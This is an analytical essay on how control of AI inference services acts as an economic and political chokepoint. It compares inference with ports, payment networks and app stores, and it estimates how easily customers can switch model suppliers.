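# Inference access as a chokepoint for economic and political power

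## What inference is and who controls access to it

Inference is running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or a block of computer code. Training is the earlier process that creates the model. Most people and firms that use a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date, never hold a copy of it. They buy inference as a remote service, sending requests over the internet to a data centre where the seller runs the model and returns the output. The seller can ration, slow or stop that service. In many cases the company that owns the data centre can do the same, and so can a government with authority over either of them.

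Ports, payment networks and app stores give their owners a similar position. Each is a chokepoint, meaning that many users must pass through it, they have few quick substitutes, and whoever controls it can exclude chosen users. This control gives leverage, which is whatever the controller can extract by threatening to withhold access. How much leverage inference gives depends partly on how it works, including what happens when somebody sends a request.

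### One request, there and back

A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion of them. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file. Inference does not change this file, and the same file can serve every customer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large expense that a developer pays once per model generation, and inference as a cost that recurs billions of times over the model's life.

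Suppose a law firm uses a contract-review application built on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American developer Anthropic. A lawyer uploads a sixty-page lease and asks which clauses let the landlord end it early. The application adds its own instructions and sends everything to Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers. It attaches a key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. Before any model runs, Anthropic's servers check that the account is in good standing, may use this model and has not exceeded its limits. If the check fails, the application receives an error code instead of an answer for the lawyer.

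If the check succeeds, software cuts the text into tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The lease, the question and the instructions might come to 30,000 tokens. The request waits for a group of specialised chips that already hold the weights in memory. Such chips are the main part of what the industry calls compute, the computing power that training and inference use. The chips run all 30,000 tokens through the weights and return a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The words appear on the lawyer's screen as the model produces them.

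AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Anthropic's list price for this model as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With an answer of 1,000 tokens, the request costs 30 cents for the input and 5 cents for the output. Anthropic also limits how much each customer can use. According to its developer page *Rate limits*, an account in the lowest of three standard tiers may send Fable models 500,000 input tokens a minute and spend $500 a month. That allows about sixteen leases a minute and about 1,430 a month, so an application sending requests at the maximum rate would reach its monthly spending limit in under an hour and a half. The API then refuses every request until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to raise the limit. The top standard tier allows eight times as many input tokens a minute and $200,000 of spending a month.

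### The supply chain

The lawyer's request depends on five kinds of business. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) groups them into infrastructure, models and applications, but this section treats all five separately because each can interrupt the service at a different speed.

The first point of control is the chip designer, most often Nvidia, which can limit the supply of chips for new data centres but has almost no control over requests to existing ones. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply in 2024, and Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, relay the concern that its choice of customers could influence who wins the AI race. Installed chips keep working, so a refusal to sell takes months or years to have an effect. Governments intervene at this stage mainly through export licences, which have the same delay.

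The cloud host, next in the chain, owns or leases the data centre and rents out the chips. It could disconnect a tenant in minutes, and the main restraint is usually its contract. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. According to InterCapital, an investment firm that summarised the filing, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Stucke and Ezrachi quote a warning that OpenAI "would be incapacitated" if Microsoft withheld its cloud, which dates from when OpenAI relied on a single host. Anthropic now has large agreements with Amazon and Google as well as SpaceX, which reduces the threat from any one of them. Amazon's position is still awkward because it invests in Anthropic and hosts it while selling rival models, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. A government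 can order a host to drop a tenant, or impose a know-your-customer rule, which requires sellers to verify who their customers are.

The model developer has the most precise control, because it usually keeps the weights and decides which accounts may use them. It can shut out one customer, one country or everybody. A government that can command the developer can do the same, nearly as quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company announced that same day that it was disabling two models for all customers. Ordinary withdrawals are slower. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date.

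Many customers buy through a fourth kind of business, a reseller or a router. A reseller offers several developers' models under one account, and a router also picks a supplier for each request. OpenRouter, for example, moves any supplier with a significant outage in the past 30 seconds to the back of the line, then favours cheaper suppliers, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If two stable suppliers charge $1 and $2 for the same model, the first gets about four requests for every one that goes to the second. Routing protects a customer when one host fails, but not when a developer withdraws a model everywhere.

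Resellers depend on the developer's schedule for retiring models. DigitalOcean gives its customers 14 days' notice of a retirement. Databricks aims to give 30 days, and if a developer allows only two weeks, it redirects traffic to a similar model for the remaining two weeks, provided the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. The division of control between host and developer also varies by contract. Anthropic sets the rate limits for Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists Google Cloud's own shutdown dates for other firms' models, and it gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku six months, from February to August 2026. A government order against one reseller closes only that route to a model, unless the order also covers the developer.

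The application comes last. Its operator can cut off users at any time, and any interruption further up the chain also reaches them. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for automating office work, that any automation relying on Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Users had to choose a replacement model themselves. Regulators of medicine, finance or law can also intervene here by barring a particular use, without touching the model.

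One company can fill several of these positions. Corrigan observes that Google runs its own cloud, trains its own models, builds applications and owns distribution channels such as Android, leaving few outsiders with leverage over it. Corrigan contrasts it with Anthropic, which depends on other firms for computing power and distribution.

### Why a seller can revoke inference

An API customer sends prompts and receives outputs but never gets the model's weights, so each request needs the supplier's consent. A factory can keep using a lathe after a dispute with the lathe's maker, but if an inference supplier cuts off a customer, the customer keeps only its past outputs and cannot generate more.

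Open-weight models are an exception because others can download and run their trained parameters. Once a customer has the file, the developer can't take it back. The developer can stop publishing new versions or sue a user who breaks the licence, but the user can still run the old file. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights has the capability without depending on a vendor's policies, its solvency or the security clearances of its staff. The preprint is a polemic, and its wider claim that the era of the big model developers is over goes well beyond this point, but its reasoning about who can take the capability away holds.

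The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off users who have downloaded the weights. But running the model requires chips, and one the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, so many users run open weights on rented servers, where the cloud host can cut them off. They are still in a better position than an API customer, since they can move the same file to another host and get the same model. Much of the leverage from controlling access also depends on whether an open-weight model is good enough to replace a frontier model for a given job.

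A provider's ability to revoke access also has a protective use, because it can shut out dangerous users as well as inconvenient ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI at the point of inference and finds that fifteen already rest on commercial technology in production, including rate limits and procedures for suspending a customer. Those tools work when a provider stands between the user and the model. When someone runs open weights on a private machine, no provider can monitor or refuse their requests.

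### The levers

Complete refusal is the bluntest instrument available to a seller. It has at least eight others.

- Refusal: the seller closes the account or rejects the request.
- Price: the seller raises its charge per token.
- Rate limits: the seller caps requests, tokens or monthly spending.
- Speed: the seller serves some customers' requests faster than others'.
- Withheld features: the seller keeps longer inputs, tool use or batch processing from some buyers.
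- Model version: the seller retires an old model, or reserves a new one for selected customers.
- Location: the seller serves some countries and not others.
- Identity: the seller demands proof of who the customer is.
- Permitted uses: the seller forbids certain purposes in its terms, and can rewrite the terms.

Sellers combine these levers. The journalist Singh (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced identity checks in 2025 for organisations wanting its most advanced models, it asked for a government ID from a country its API supported. The identity check was therefore also a location check. OpenAI warns that even verified customers need a separate review or approval for some models and features. According to Ansari, Anthropic's published misuse policy moves a customer from throttling to suspension to termination.

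Customers can see a price rise or a closed account, but quality of service, which includes speed, reliability, usage limits and features, is harder to judge from outside. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that this is where to expect abuse, because small delays can ruin a real-time product, outsiders can't see a request's place in the queue, and the seller can always cite capacity or safety. The argument rests on economic theory, and the paper reports no measured case of such abuse. Anthropic, for example, says its limits are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity, and tells customers that the published figures are maximums, with no guaranteed minimum. A seller short of chips could publish the same terms as one deliberately restricting a competitor.

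Limits on volume may also matter more than they used to. Ansari notes that developers now get better results from the same weights by using more computing power on each answer, through longer chains of reasoning or repeated attempts. A cap on tokens therefore partly limits how hard a problem the customer can solve with such a model.

### Inference, training, data and distribution

Power over inference is easy to confuse with other kinds of power over AI, and the same companies often hold several kinds at once. Corrigan distinguishes four chokepoints: computing resources, data, access to models, and distribution. Control of inference draws on computing resources and access to models.

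Control of training determines who can create a frontier model, but it works slowly and does not affect finished models. A supplier of inference can act on a finished model within hours. Public rules have mostly focused on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari found no duty tied to inference in any of the three threshold schemes surveyed, which came from the EU, the United States and Britain.

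Control of data affects what a developer can build or what an application can look up. Corrigan gives the example of Microsoft, which raised the price of access to its Bing search index shortly after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. Soon after the price increase, DuckDuckGo, a search company that relied on that access, launched a competing feature. Control of distribution affects which product people encounter first. Google, for example, made its own Gemini the default assistant on its Pixel phones. A firm with a better model can lose to a firm whose weaker model comes installed on the phone, even if no supplier of inference has refused anyone service.

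Suppliers and customers along the chain can depend on each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, points out that large corporate customers can exert real influence over the companies that supply them. Similarly, a host would not want to lose a developer that needs its chips. The existence of nine levers therefore settles little by itself. It matters who gains power over whom by using them, whether developers over the businesses that build on their models, hosts over developers, or governments over all of these and over users abroad. It also matters how long that power lasts once those subject to it start looking for another supplier.

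## Chokepoints in ports, payment networks and app stores

Those who control straits, payment systems and app stores have already cut people off, and these cases show how much power that gave them and how long it lasted. A chokepoint requires both a lack of quick substitutes and the power to exclude chosen users. Monopolies, shortages and popular products can resemble chokepoints without meeting both conditions.

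A monopolist is the only seller of something, and its usual power is over price. If buyers can easily resell the product, as they can with salt, the monopolist can't keep it from one particular person. A firm can also control a chokepoint without being a monopolist. In September 2021 the US judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had more than 55% of the market for mobile game transactions, but that the evidence did not show it was a monopolist under antitrust law. A year earlier Apple had removed one of the world's most popular games from its App Store within hours. Several owners can also control a chokepoint together, as a group of railways did with the terminals at St Louis in a 1912 case that shaped American law on refusal to supply.

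A shortage delays people without anyone choosing whom to delay. Drought in 2023 and 2024 cut the number of ships the Panama Canal could take. Ladnier, in *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions*, treats drought as a separate risk from the political risk at the canal's ports. But a shortage can become a political risk too, because whoever hands out the scarce places can start favouring some applicants.

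Popularity alone gives little power. A weather website may have a hundred million readers, but a reader it blocks can open another site in seconds. Leaving a service is harder when its users would have to move together. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) gives the example of Facebook, where a user loses a lot by moving to a rival unless everyone else moves too.

### Dependence in trade and in networks

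The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes two ways that trade can increase a country's power. The supply effect is that imports can make the country richer and better armed. The influence effect comes from its ability to stop the trade. A trading partner that gains a lot from the relationship, and could replace it only through a long and painful adjustment, will concede a good deal to keep it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so Germany could have ended the trade much more easily than Bulgaria could.

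Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman look at networks, in which a state can put pressure on a country it barely trades with if both rely on the same hub. A new member gains most by joining the hub that others already use, and each one that joins makes the hub more attractive to the next. Swift, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, grew this way from about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The founding banks wanted to save money, and partly to avoid depending on a messaging system owned by a competitor, the First National City Bank of New York. Governments later put Swift to political use, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence and divide into two effects.

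The panopticon effect is the power of a state with authority over a hub to collect information about everyone who uses it. Swift turned down a request for its records from an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could enforce subpoenas against Swift, which kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, and Swift complied. To use this power, a state needs physical or legal reach over the hub and domestic law that lets it demand the data. European privacy law, for instance, limits what internet companies may store, which leaves European governments less to collect.

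The chokepoint effect is the power to exclude others from a hub or penalise them for using it. It requires authority over the hub and a legal means of ordering a cut-off. It works best when there are only one or two hubs. If these fall under different governments, the governments have to cooperate.

A state can have the power to collect data through its companies without having the power to make them cut others off. Farrell and Newman found that the United States took a great deal of data from its internet companies but rarely told them whom to cut off, partly because it lacked the legal tools and partly because it profited from an open internet. The order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 shows that an American government has since been willing to use the second power on a technology company.

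The main opposing view comes from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that dependence usually runs both ways and that new hubs appear over time, so lopsided networks even out. Farrell and Newman answer that a challenger to an established hub must persuade many users to move at once, and that finance and the internet became more centralised as they grew. But they limit their claim to the short and medium term, because each use of a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to build alternatives. Their evidence, which they call a plausibility probe, is two case histories in which the United States plays the leading part. These histories do not measure how much exclusion harmed the countries or firms subjected to it.

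### The Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran closed it after the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February 2026. *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz* (Labh, 2026) describes strikes on ships and mines laid across the passage. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counted about 130 ships a day in February and 6 a day in March.

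The countries around the Gulf lost much of their trade, though less than the shipping figures suggest, partly because some oil left by pipeline. Trade data in *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (Global Issues, 2026) show that the combined goods exports of seven Gulf economies were down 21% by value in April. Higher prices offset part of the drop, so the quantities probably fell further.

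Iran then began to let some ships through. Heerman and Wessel (2026), in *Chokepoints and coercion*, report that it favoured vessels linked to countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Operators had to email details of the cargo, origin, destination, flag, owner, manager and crew nationalities. A new Iranian agency announced charges of up to $2 million per passage. Iran was using both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because these details gave it the information it needed to choose whom to exclude. Heerman and Wessel worry more about this selection than about the charges, which they put at about $1 a barrel and expect markets to absorb.

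Importing countries relied first on their reserves. In March the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, the largest release in its history. *The Strait of Hormuz* (Ferragamo 2026) reports that almost 21 million barrels a day crossed the strait in the first half of 2025, so the release equalled about 19 days of normal traffic. Saudi Arabia sent more oil through its pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, which can carry 5 to 7 million barrels a day, but congestion slowed loading there and the port was within reach of drones. Liquefied natural gas was harder to replace because, as Ladnier notes, it has no strategic reserve and exporters can't reroute it when the strait closes.

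By the autumn the strait was only partly closed. *Making the Strait of Hormuz less relevant would cost $40 billion* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the data firm Kpler's figures of 10.5 million barrels a day since early October, compared with 13.5 million before the war. Kpler's count is apparently narrower than Ferragamo's. Crude oil cost about $83 a barrel in late November, up from $65 a year earlier. The IEA estimates that building enough pipeline and port capacity to bypass the strait would cost $40 billion, or $2 on each barrel exported from the Middle East.

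Iran suffered heavily for its control of the strait. The United States blockaded Iranian ships and goods soon after the closure, and about 90% of Iran's capacity to export crude oil is on a single island, Kharg. A ceasefire agreed in mid-June had collapsed by mid-July, and American forces attacked Iran's Qeshm Island in November. The United States also disputes Iran's legal claim that the strait falls under innocent passage, which gives a coastal state some discretion over foreign ships. It insists on transit passage, which gives the coastal state almost none.

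Whether a place is a chokepoint depends on who needs to pass through it. In 2019, Farrell and Newman used oil as an example of a market with no single point of control. This was partly right for buyers, who could get oil elsewhere at a higher price. Kuwait had no alternative, because its oil leaves by sea through the Strait of Hormuz.

### Payment networks

In March 2012 the European Union cut Iranian banks off from international payment messages as part of its campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. On 15 March, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) made it illegal to supply specialised financial messaging to the banks on the EU's sanctions list. Swift (2012) announced the same day that, as a company under Belgian law, it had to obey and would disconnect the banks at 16:00 GMT on 17 March. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put their number at about 30.

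The Iranian banks kept their funds, because Swift does not hold or move money, but they lost the standard way to send payment instructions to foreign banks. Farrell and Newman write that most of the major institutions, including the central bank, were left outside the international payment system. No one has isolated the cost of losing Swift, because the EU also imposed an oil embargo that year and other sanctions were already in force. The best evidence that it was high is that Iran made regaining access a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement provided for it. In the meantime, Iranian traders used slower and more expensive methods, including exchange houses and gold.

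Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could easily have made the cut-off alone. The EU had legal authority over Swift but acted partly under American pressure. A US Senate committee had voted in February 2012 for language allowing sanctions on Swift itself. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened sanctions again. The EU objected, but Swift disconnected important Iranian banks anyway. This suggests that a government can control a hub outside its territory if the hub's members depend on access to that government's markets.

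France, Germany and Britain responded in 2019 by setting up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed its first transaction in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. INSTEX was a legal alternative, but it helped Iran very little because few companies were willing to risk American penalties by using it.

Visa and MasterCard cut off WikiLeaks without a law or court order. After the website published secret US diplomatic cables in late 2010, several companies stopped dealing with it within days. MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010) names Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Amazon and the internet-address service EveryDNS, and describes intense pressure from the US government. Visa and MasterCard were competitors and neither had a monopoly on payments, but WikiLeaks lost card donations because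 both refused it at the same time.

WikiLeaks said that the refusals had cost it 95% of its revenue and that it needed $3.5 million to operate for another year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business*. DW's *Silenced* (2011) reported that it stopped publishing cables in October 2011 to raise money. Finextra's *European Commission says WikiLeaks blockade does not break anti-trust rules* puts the total loss at more than $20 million. That figure is hard to check because it depends on how long donations would have stayed as high as they were when the cables were in the news.

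WikiLeaks took about nineteen months to find a partial way round the banking blockade. In July 2012 it announced that it could accept cards again through Carte Bleue, a French affiliate of Visa, according to *WikiLeaks 'back open for donations' after banking blockade* (2012). An American charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, also began collecting donations for WikiLeaks that year. The card networks would have had to cut off the charity as well to stop that money. The foundation's board concluded in late 2017 that the blockade was over and probably had been for some time.

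The European Commission thought it unlikely that card companies had broken EU competition rules by blocking payments to WikiLeaks, according to NDTV's *Card firms' block on WikiLeaks did not break rules*. The European Parliament, however, asked for objective rules on when card schemes may refuse a customer, Computerworld reported. WikiLeaks' side won a narrower case in Iceland. American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments* describes a 2013 ruling that gave Valitor, the local partner of Visa and MasterCard, 15 days to resume processing or pay 800,000 kronur (about $6,800) a day. The court held Valitor to its contract with DataCell, which collected the donations.

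### Apple's App Store

For most of the iPhone's history, developers could reach ordinary users only through Apple's App Store. Apple reviews each app and update before release, and can reject it or remove it later. In 2020 it took 30% of most sales of digital goods inside apps and required developers to use its payment system for them. From 2021 it charged 15% to developers earning up to $1 million a year. Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the case over these rules, found that the store's operating margin had exceeded 75%.

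On 13 August 2020 the developer Epic Games deliberately broke Apple's rules by adding its own, cheaper payment option to the iPhone version of its game Fortnite. Apple removed the game the same day. Existing players could keep playing but got no updates, and new players could not download the game. Epic told the court that 116 million people had registered for Fortnite on Apple's mobile devices, that 63% of them played it only there, and that daily players on those devices fell by more than 60% within weeks. But only about 7% of the game's revenue had come from Apple's devices. Most of the rest came from consoles and PCs, so Epic could afford a long lawsuit.

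Epic lost most of that lawsuit. The judge ordered it to pay Apple 30% of what it had collected through its own payment option, but she also ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. From May 2022, iPhone owners could play Fortnite in a web browser through Microsoft's cloud gaming service. The game itself returned to iPhones in the EU in August 2024, after the EU's Digital Markets Act forced Apple to allow other app stores. It returned to the American App Store in May 2025, after four years and nine months away and shortly after the judge found Apple in contempt of her order.

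When Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store, it lost its share of the game's sales and spent years in litigation, but it gave up far less than Iran risked at Hormuz. In August 2020 the judge let the removal stand but blocked Apple's plan to also cut off Epic's access to the tools it needed to maintain Unreal Engine, because that would have harmed the many other game developers who use the software and had no part in the dispute.

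### Five conditions for leverage

These cases suggest five conditions that together give a controller leverage.

Concentration is the share of traffic that one controller, or a few acting alike, can stop. Swift alone carried almost all international payment messages. Visa and MasterCard had to block payments to WikiLeaks at the same time for the block to have the effect it did.

Dependence is the share of the victim's income or activity that passes through the chokepoint. The App Store carried about 7% of Fortnite's revenue, and Epic, the game's maker, fought Apple for years. Payment companies carried 95% of WikiLeaks' revenue, and WikiLeaks stopped publishing within eleven months of being cut off.

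Slow substitution means the victim needs a long time to find another route. The time differs between users of the same chokepoint, as it did for oil and liquefied gas in the Gulf. Stockpiles also matter because they let the victim keep operating while it looks for an alternative.

A controller can target a user if it can recognise that user and exclude them alone. Swift and Apple could do this easily because each Swift member and Apple developer has an account. To target ships, Iran needed them to report who owned and crewed them. An intermediary can defeat targeting, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation did by taking donations for WikiLeaks in its own name.

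Whether a controller loses little by denying access depends on lost sales, legal penalties and retaliation, and on customers who leave later because they fear the same treatment. The card companies lost only their fees on one organisation's donations, while Iran lost much of its own trade and brought more attacks on itself.

The conditions overlap, since a concentrated network is one reason substitution is slow. Concentration, dependence and slow substitution determine how much a cut-off hurts the victim. Whether the controller is likely to carry it out depends on how well it can target the cut-off and how much it would lose itself. The threat can fail if any one condition is weak. Whether inference meets the conditions depends largely on how quickly its users can move to another model.

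### How much a threat is worth

The first three conditions can be turned into a rough sum of money. The most a victim would pay to avoid a cut-off is

L = d × T + M + W

where d is the loss per day without the service, T is the number of days needed to get a substitute working, M is the cost of moving, and W is the lasting loss if the substitute is worse. It is a ceiling, and a controller that bargains badly, or whose threat nobody believes, will get less.

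A hypothetical company would lose $1 million a day if cut off, and would need 20 days and $2 million to switch to an equally good supplier. It would pay up to $22 million to avoid the cut-off. If it had prepared so that it could switch in two days for $0.2 million, it would pay up to $2.2 million. The daily loss is the same in both cases, but preparation cuts the controller's leverage by 90%.

The lasting loss from a worse supplier can exceed the other losses. Suppose the company switches in two days, but its new supplier is slightly worse, which costs it 1% of that daily $1 million, or $10,000 a day, for three years. The total is about $11 million, five times the cost of the switch. The original supplier can therefore keep a good deal of leverage even when customers can switch quickly, if the alternative is worse.

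The controller's own losses limit what it can credibly threaten. Suppose a supplier would lose $5 million in sales by cutting off a customer. The threat makes sense if the customer would pay up to $22 million to keep access. If the customer would pay no more than $2.2 million, the supplier would lose more by cutting it off than it could have gained from it, though it might still do so to frighten others.

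The same reasoning roughly limits what Iran can charge at Hormuz in the long run. A $2 million toll on a supertanker carrying two million barrels is $1 a barrel, while the IEA puts the cost of building around the strait at $2 a barrel. An exporter with a safe bypass would have little reason to pay Iran much more than the bypass costs. Until the pipelines exist, the limit is far higher, because some exporters' only alternative is to sell nothing. Iran's position is therefore strongest now, and using it has given its neighbours a reason to start building pipelines.

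The formula understates the danger to a victim that may not survive until the substitute is ready. WikiLeaks warned in October 2011 that it would have to close by the end of the year, and its first workaround was nine months away. The loss is then the whole organisation, even if the substitute would have been cheap. Such a victim can also pay little, so a controller would get little money from it but could silence it just by waiting.

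## How easily users of frontier inference can switch

A business that loses its inference supplier can usually replace it much faster than WikiLeaks found a way to take card payments. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and a programmer can often redirect requests by changing a few lines of code. Getting equally good results is harder, and how much harder depends on what the business used the model for.

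### Who sells frontier inference

A few companies receive most of the money spent on AI models, though surveys disagree about which of them leads. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A survey by a16z gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending. Both are investment firms, and neither is neutral, since Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which uses payment records from Ramp's business customers, reports that 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic in August and 39.8% paid OpenAI. These figures count every business that paid, whatever the amount, so they don't measure shares of spending.

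Open-weight models are so cheap that their share of tokens is much larger than their share of spending. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that the four leading US developers received 95% of spending on the company's router in June, with Anthropic receiving 61%. Open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens for less than 4% of the money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 to 23% in July. Those four developers' volume nearly tripled over the same six months, but other developers' volume grew much faster.

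A seller can have a large market share but little leverage. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal sellers. On OpenRouter in 2025, programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored almost 8,000. But translation customers used some of the least capable models and paid about $0.17 per million input tokens, so they could probably have replaced the leading seller with little loss.

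Most businesses still rely mainly on one supplier. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported in early 2026 that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Demirer and colleagues found in records of individual firms on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that the share using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm using three models there could still have had one supplier. By contrast, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average.

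### Why switching looks easy

The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each. Closed models gave customers less choice, since most had a single host and the number of companies making them stayed at ten from April 2025. Customers can also name a fallback model in routing software, which sends requests there if the preferred model fails.

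The leading models change often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December existed in February. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that use of an improved model stabilizes within a few weeks.

Much of this movement was between models from the same company. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of six popular models for about twenty days before and after. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost almost no use. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier that month, mostly attracted new use and took little from Google's rivals. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, so other events may have affected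 them. They still suggest that customers adopt a new version quickly when the supplier stays the same, and that competing suppliers gain mostly from new projects. A supplier's threat to cut off a customer puts existing projects at risk, and these seem to move less.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond to price by comparing hosts that sold the same open-weight model on the same day, which rules out differences between models. A host that raised its price by 10% lost about 10% of its tokens. That is a modest loss given that competitors offer identical weights, and part of it comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts. Customers may stay because hosts differ in speed and reliability. The estimate doesn't show how many customers would leave Anthropic for OpenAI after a price rise, because sellers of closed models rarely change their prices.

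Prices for a fixed level of quality have fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At the estimated rate, a job that costs $1 million this year would cost about $77,000 next year, so a supplier could not charge much for it for long. But a customer who always wants the newest model sees a much smaller fall, or none. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept their launch price, and that new versions often cost the same as the old ones. Suppliers have cut prices more recently. Ramp's measure of what businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March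 2026 to $0.68 in early September, partly because customers chose cheaper models.

### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The strongest evidence that American customers have alternatives is their use of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report which found that startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They had already acknowledged the models' advantages in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

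The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want to build up American open models, and they warn that removing the existing models later would take years. If removal would take that long, a company that has built its products on open weights also finds it hard to switch, although no developer can cut it off.

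Estimates of companies' use of open-weight models vary widely. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports Databricks figures in which these models' share of business customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. On Vercel's router the share reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But Ramp found in August that only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI paid for platforms offering open-weight models. Ramp thinks this figure is too high because the platforms also sell closed models, though it would miss companies running open-weight models on their own servers.

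The figures are compatible if a small number of companies send huge volumes of simple work to cheap models. The cost of switching helps explain why these companies would switch first. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models 87% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. If switching costs $50,000 in staff time, a company spending $100,000 a year on closed models would save $87,000 a year and recover the cost in about seven months. A company spending $10 million a year would recover it in about two days.

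### What keeps customers where they are

Changing the address to which software sends its requests is a small part of switching suppliers. An insurer that uses a model to read claims would first have to rewrite its instructions, because models respond differently to the same wording. Then it would have to connect the new model to its policy records, set new permissions, and test the model on past claims, since its errors will differ from the old model's even if there are fewer of them. The insurer's lawyers and security staff would have to approve how the new supplier handles customer data. Taboga also lists users' conversation history with one supplier, which they can't easily take with them.

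Taboga sees evidence of these costs in how much more customers paid for closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Some of the price difference must have paid for better performance, so it overstates the cost of switching. Taboga also reports that the startup Lindy switched anyway, moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

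Some customers can't use a model unless a company takes legal responsibility for it. Taboga's examples are banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, which need records of how a supplier handles their data and someone to sue if things go wrong. Downloaded model weights provide neither, but a cloud company that hosts the model under contract can provide both. This obstacle is therefore weaker when customers use open weights through an established host than when they run them on their own servers.

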